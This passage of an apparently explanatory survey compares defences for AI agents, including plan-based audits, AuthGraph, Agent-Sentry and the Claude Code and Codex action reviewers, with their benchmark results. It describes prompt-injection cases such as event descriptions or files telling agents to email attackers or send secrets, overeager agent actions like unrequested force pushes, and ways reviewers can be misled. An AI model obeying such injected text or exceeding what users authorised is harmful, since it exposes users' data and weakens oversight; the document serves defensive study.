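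In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an injected instruction to email the attacker, and the agent tries to follow it. The code blocks the call because sending email isn't in the plan.

Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs to measure what each kind of check adds.

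| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with at least one flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| Whether the tool is in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| The tool and its arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| The tool, its arguments and the order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The simplest check provides most of the protection, and checking the order of steps adds little relative to its drawbacks. About 15 percent of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out, so the plans are too narrow for a good deal of ordinary work.

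Shavit found two ways to reduce the false alarms. The first was to let the agent freely use tools that only read the user's own data, because an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. This exception excludes fetching web pages, since the address can carry stolen data out. With the exception and no check on the order of steps, the audit flagged 25.4 percent of harmless tasks, and 4.3 percent of attacks reached their harmful step. The second was to have a reasoning model review the flagged calls. In one set of runs, this lowered the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6 to 21.1 percent without clearing any of the 226 harmful calls. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would still have about 2,100 flagged, so the audit is more useful for blocking actions than for sending alerts to analysts.

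Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, also start with a plan written from the request and the list of tools. Their system, AuthGraph, specifies which tools the agent may use and where each important argument should come from. A second graph records what the agent did, and AuthGraph compares the two.

Suppose a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains the instruction to book flight `EVIL-123`. A check on tool names would allow `book_flight`, because the user did ask for a flight. AuthGraph's plan requires the flight number to come from the flight search. The search returned only `FL-456` and `FL-789`, so AuthGraph catches the substitution. Turning off this check on sources raised the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 1 to 18 percent. A task takes 1.87 times as long with AuthGraph as without it.

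Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, and their co-authors learn from an agent's earlier runs instead of writing a new plan for every request. Agent-Sentry has three layers:

1. A classifier looks at the sequence of tools and the source of each argument, and labels the call as allowed, blocked or unclear.
2. For unclear calls, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, have appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source.
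3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the call with the user's prompt.

In one example, the same email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others, so a list of approved addresses can't separate the two cases. Agent-Sentry treats the address as unclear because it came from untrusted data. The judge then blocks the email because the user had asked only to delete a calendar event.

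In its headline result, Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3 percent of successful injections and allows 95.1 percent of harmless runs, but the researchers fitted that version on the same runs they used to test it. The table gives their result on runs not used for fitting, which is a fairer estimate.

| | Intent-graph audit | AuthGraph | Agent-Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the expected behaviour | The request and the list of tools | The request and the list of tools | Earlier runs, and the request in unclear cases |
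| Effect on attacks | Successes fall from 45.7% to 3.3% | Successes fall from 40% to 1% | Blocks 93.2% of attacks that would have succeeded |
| Effect on harmless work | Flags 40% of tasks | Completed tasks fall from 79% to 76% | Blocks 12.9% of runs |
| Data used | Tool calls | Tool calls and their results | Tool calls and their results |
| System events used | No | No | No |

The figures in different columns aren't directly comparable. Shavit and Agent-Sentry replayed recorded runs, so agents couldn't look for another route after a block. The AuthGraph results are more informative because they show how many tasks agents still completed. The Agent-Sentry figures also combine AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. AuthGraph did well on AgentDyn too, cutting successful attacks from 39 to 2 percent while completed tasks fell only from 53 to 51 percent.

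These tests may overstate the danger from newer agents. Shavit ran 20 attacks on GPT-5.2, a more recent model than the one in the recordings, and it followed none of the injected instructions. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, but that is far below the old baseline of 45.7 percent.

The results probably won't carry over fully to coding agents on laptops. In AgentDojo, sending an email and reading a calendar are separate tools, so a list of permitted tools greatly limits what an agent may do. A coding agent uses one shell tool for almost everything. A plan for "fix the build" would have to include the shell, and the code would then have to check the command. In Shavit's plans, 61 percent of the steps put no limit on the arguments. Sequeira and Iqbal say they designed their system for agents with a specific purpose, such as an email assistant.

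### Judging each action before it runs

A model can judge shell commands without a complete plan, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. Its first stage is fast, gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags a command, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the complete system allowed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions. With so few examples, the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 percent.

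In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a force push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its general approach is to read vague requests narrowly. Anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. This is a sensible default, but the misses show that a model can't always apply it.

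If a model doesn't review an agent's actions, the reviewer is often a person who isn't paying much attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Their rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts, which suggests that fatigue was part of the cause.

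About 10 percent of auto mode sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one block, so these blocks, like other denials, are too frequent to send to analysts as alerts.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. It judges an action only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer examined 720 and refused 7. In tests with synthetic cases, it caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out. It doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so it would not normally have saved `.env.old` either.

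### What the judge should read

Like the second model in AgentSight, ADR's models read text that an attacker may have written, so a hidden instruction could target them too. Li and colleagues list this as a risk and respond by fixing the versions of the prompts and models and rerunning both benchmarks before any change. This should catch a change that accidentally weakens the detector, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who writes something new.

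Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, which are the text an attacker is most likely to control. If a file tells the agent to send `.env` to a web address for "validation", the classifier can judge the action without seeing the file, because nothing in the user's request called for sending passwords to an outside site. Leaving out the agent's explanations also prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results back made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions.

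The reviewing model in Shavit's audit also receives no tool results. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar design in Google's browser. A separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, and it receives only a description of the action, not the text of the web page.

Hiding the results makes some questions impossible to answer. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, Anthropic's classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The classifier would also have difficulty detecting the fake flight number, which AuthGraph catches by searching the original results. Hiding the results also gives incomplete protection, because an agent can copy an attacker's words into a command that the judge reads. Shavit tells the reviewing model to treat arguments as untrusted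 data, but didn't test attacks designed to persuade it.

AuthGraph has a similar weakness. An attacker can't influence the first plan, because the model that writes it reads only the request and the list of tools. However, for a request such as "check my inbox and reply to urgent emails", AuthGraph has to extend the plan after reading the inbox. It allows only tools that the first plan listed for that step. This limits the harm, but a malicious email can still influence what the agent does with those tools. Wang and colleagues exclude requests like "do what the email says", arguing that the user has chosen to trust the email. They also exclude attacks that corrupt the proper source, such as the flight search.

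Sequeira and Iqbal call a language model brittle when it is the only defence, and their results support this. With a carefully tuned prompt, their judge model, used alone, allowed 98.0 percent of harmless runs and blocked 95.4 percent of attacks. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0 percent of harmless runs and blocked 75.5 percent of attacks. In the main version of Agent-Sentry, the judge therefore decides only about 3 percent of actions. It receives short excerpts of untrusted text, marked as data, and checks them for commands where there should be ordinary content. It could still miss a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

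In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injected instructions succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and in 5.83 percent with OpenAI's reviewer switched on. No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate for Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent without auto mode, so the result reflects those models more than the classifier. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test. Trębacz and colleagues had themselves found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

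### When the request itself is harmful

Even a perfect judge of whether actions serve the request would approve the departing employee's copy of the customer database and the search for key files in the s1ngularity attack, because both actions do what the request asked. Shavit tested a version of this problem in which another person takes over partway through a session. The audit detected the takeover no better than chance, because the new person's requests produced new plans and the agent followed them.

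Copty and colleagues respond by comparing behaviour with the agent's purpose instead of the request. They tested this on 887 generated examples, sorted into legitimate use, requests outside the agent's role, deliberate misuse and attacks. When a model was given a profile of the agent's purpose instead of its raw configuration and policies, its average F1 score across the four groups rose from 45 to 79 percent. For requests outside the role, the score rose from 8 to 76 percent. The profile also helped on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.949, against 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, a monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request. However, the AgentDojo result concerns injected instructions, so it isn't evidence about dishonest users.

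A profile should work best for an agent with a narrow role. A travel-booking agent has no reason to copy a customer database, but a general coding agent might do so during a legitimate migration. The coding agent's profile would need a specific rule about customer data, so the test would again be whether someone had permitted the action.

Auto mode has rules for the most serious cases. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside the trusted services of the user's company, even if the user asks. This rule stops an agent from helping with a theft in auto mode, but the company needs other controls to stop an employee who switches to another mode or runs the command by hand.

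### Starting from an endpoint alert

ADR, the three planning systems and the action judges all rely on the agent's side of the record, so they can miss what a script does when the call that runs it looks innocent. The `sync_cache.sh` script, for example, sent private keys to an outsider. *AgentSpy* covers this gap by applying fixed rules to the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. These rules can detect that a script read the keys, but not whether the user wanted it to.

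OpenAI (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence for Codex on its staff's computers. When the endpoint security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads the matching Codex logs, which include the original request, tool calls and results, approvals and any blocked network connections. The agent then gives the security team an analysis to help them distinguish expected behaviour, honest mistakes and activity that needs escalation.

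This seems the most practical way to add the user's request to EDR. The triage agent examines only sessions that have already triggered an alert, which lowers the cost and means fewer private prompts are read. The process also starts from an event that the monitored agent can't hide by misreporting its actions. But it misses harm that triggers no endpoint alert, and OpenAI publishes no figures on how often the triage agent is right.

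Knowing the user's request would have helped with several of the ambiguous alerts from coding agents. A request to install Python would explain why Codex kept trying to download an installer from python.org. On the Mac with the tunnel, a request to make the advertising dashboard available away from the laptop would make the innocent explanation much more likely, though the analyst would still have to check that the developer typed it.
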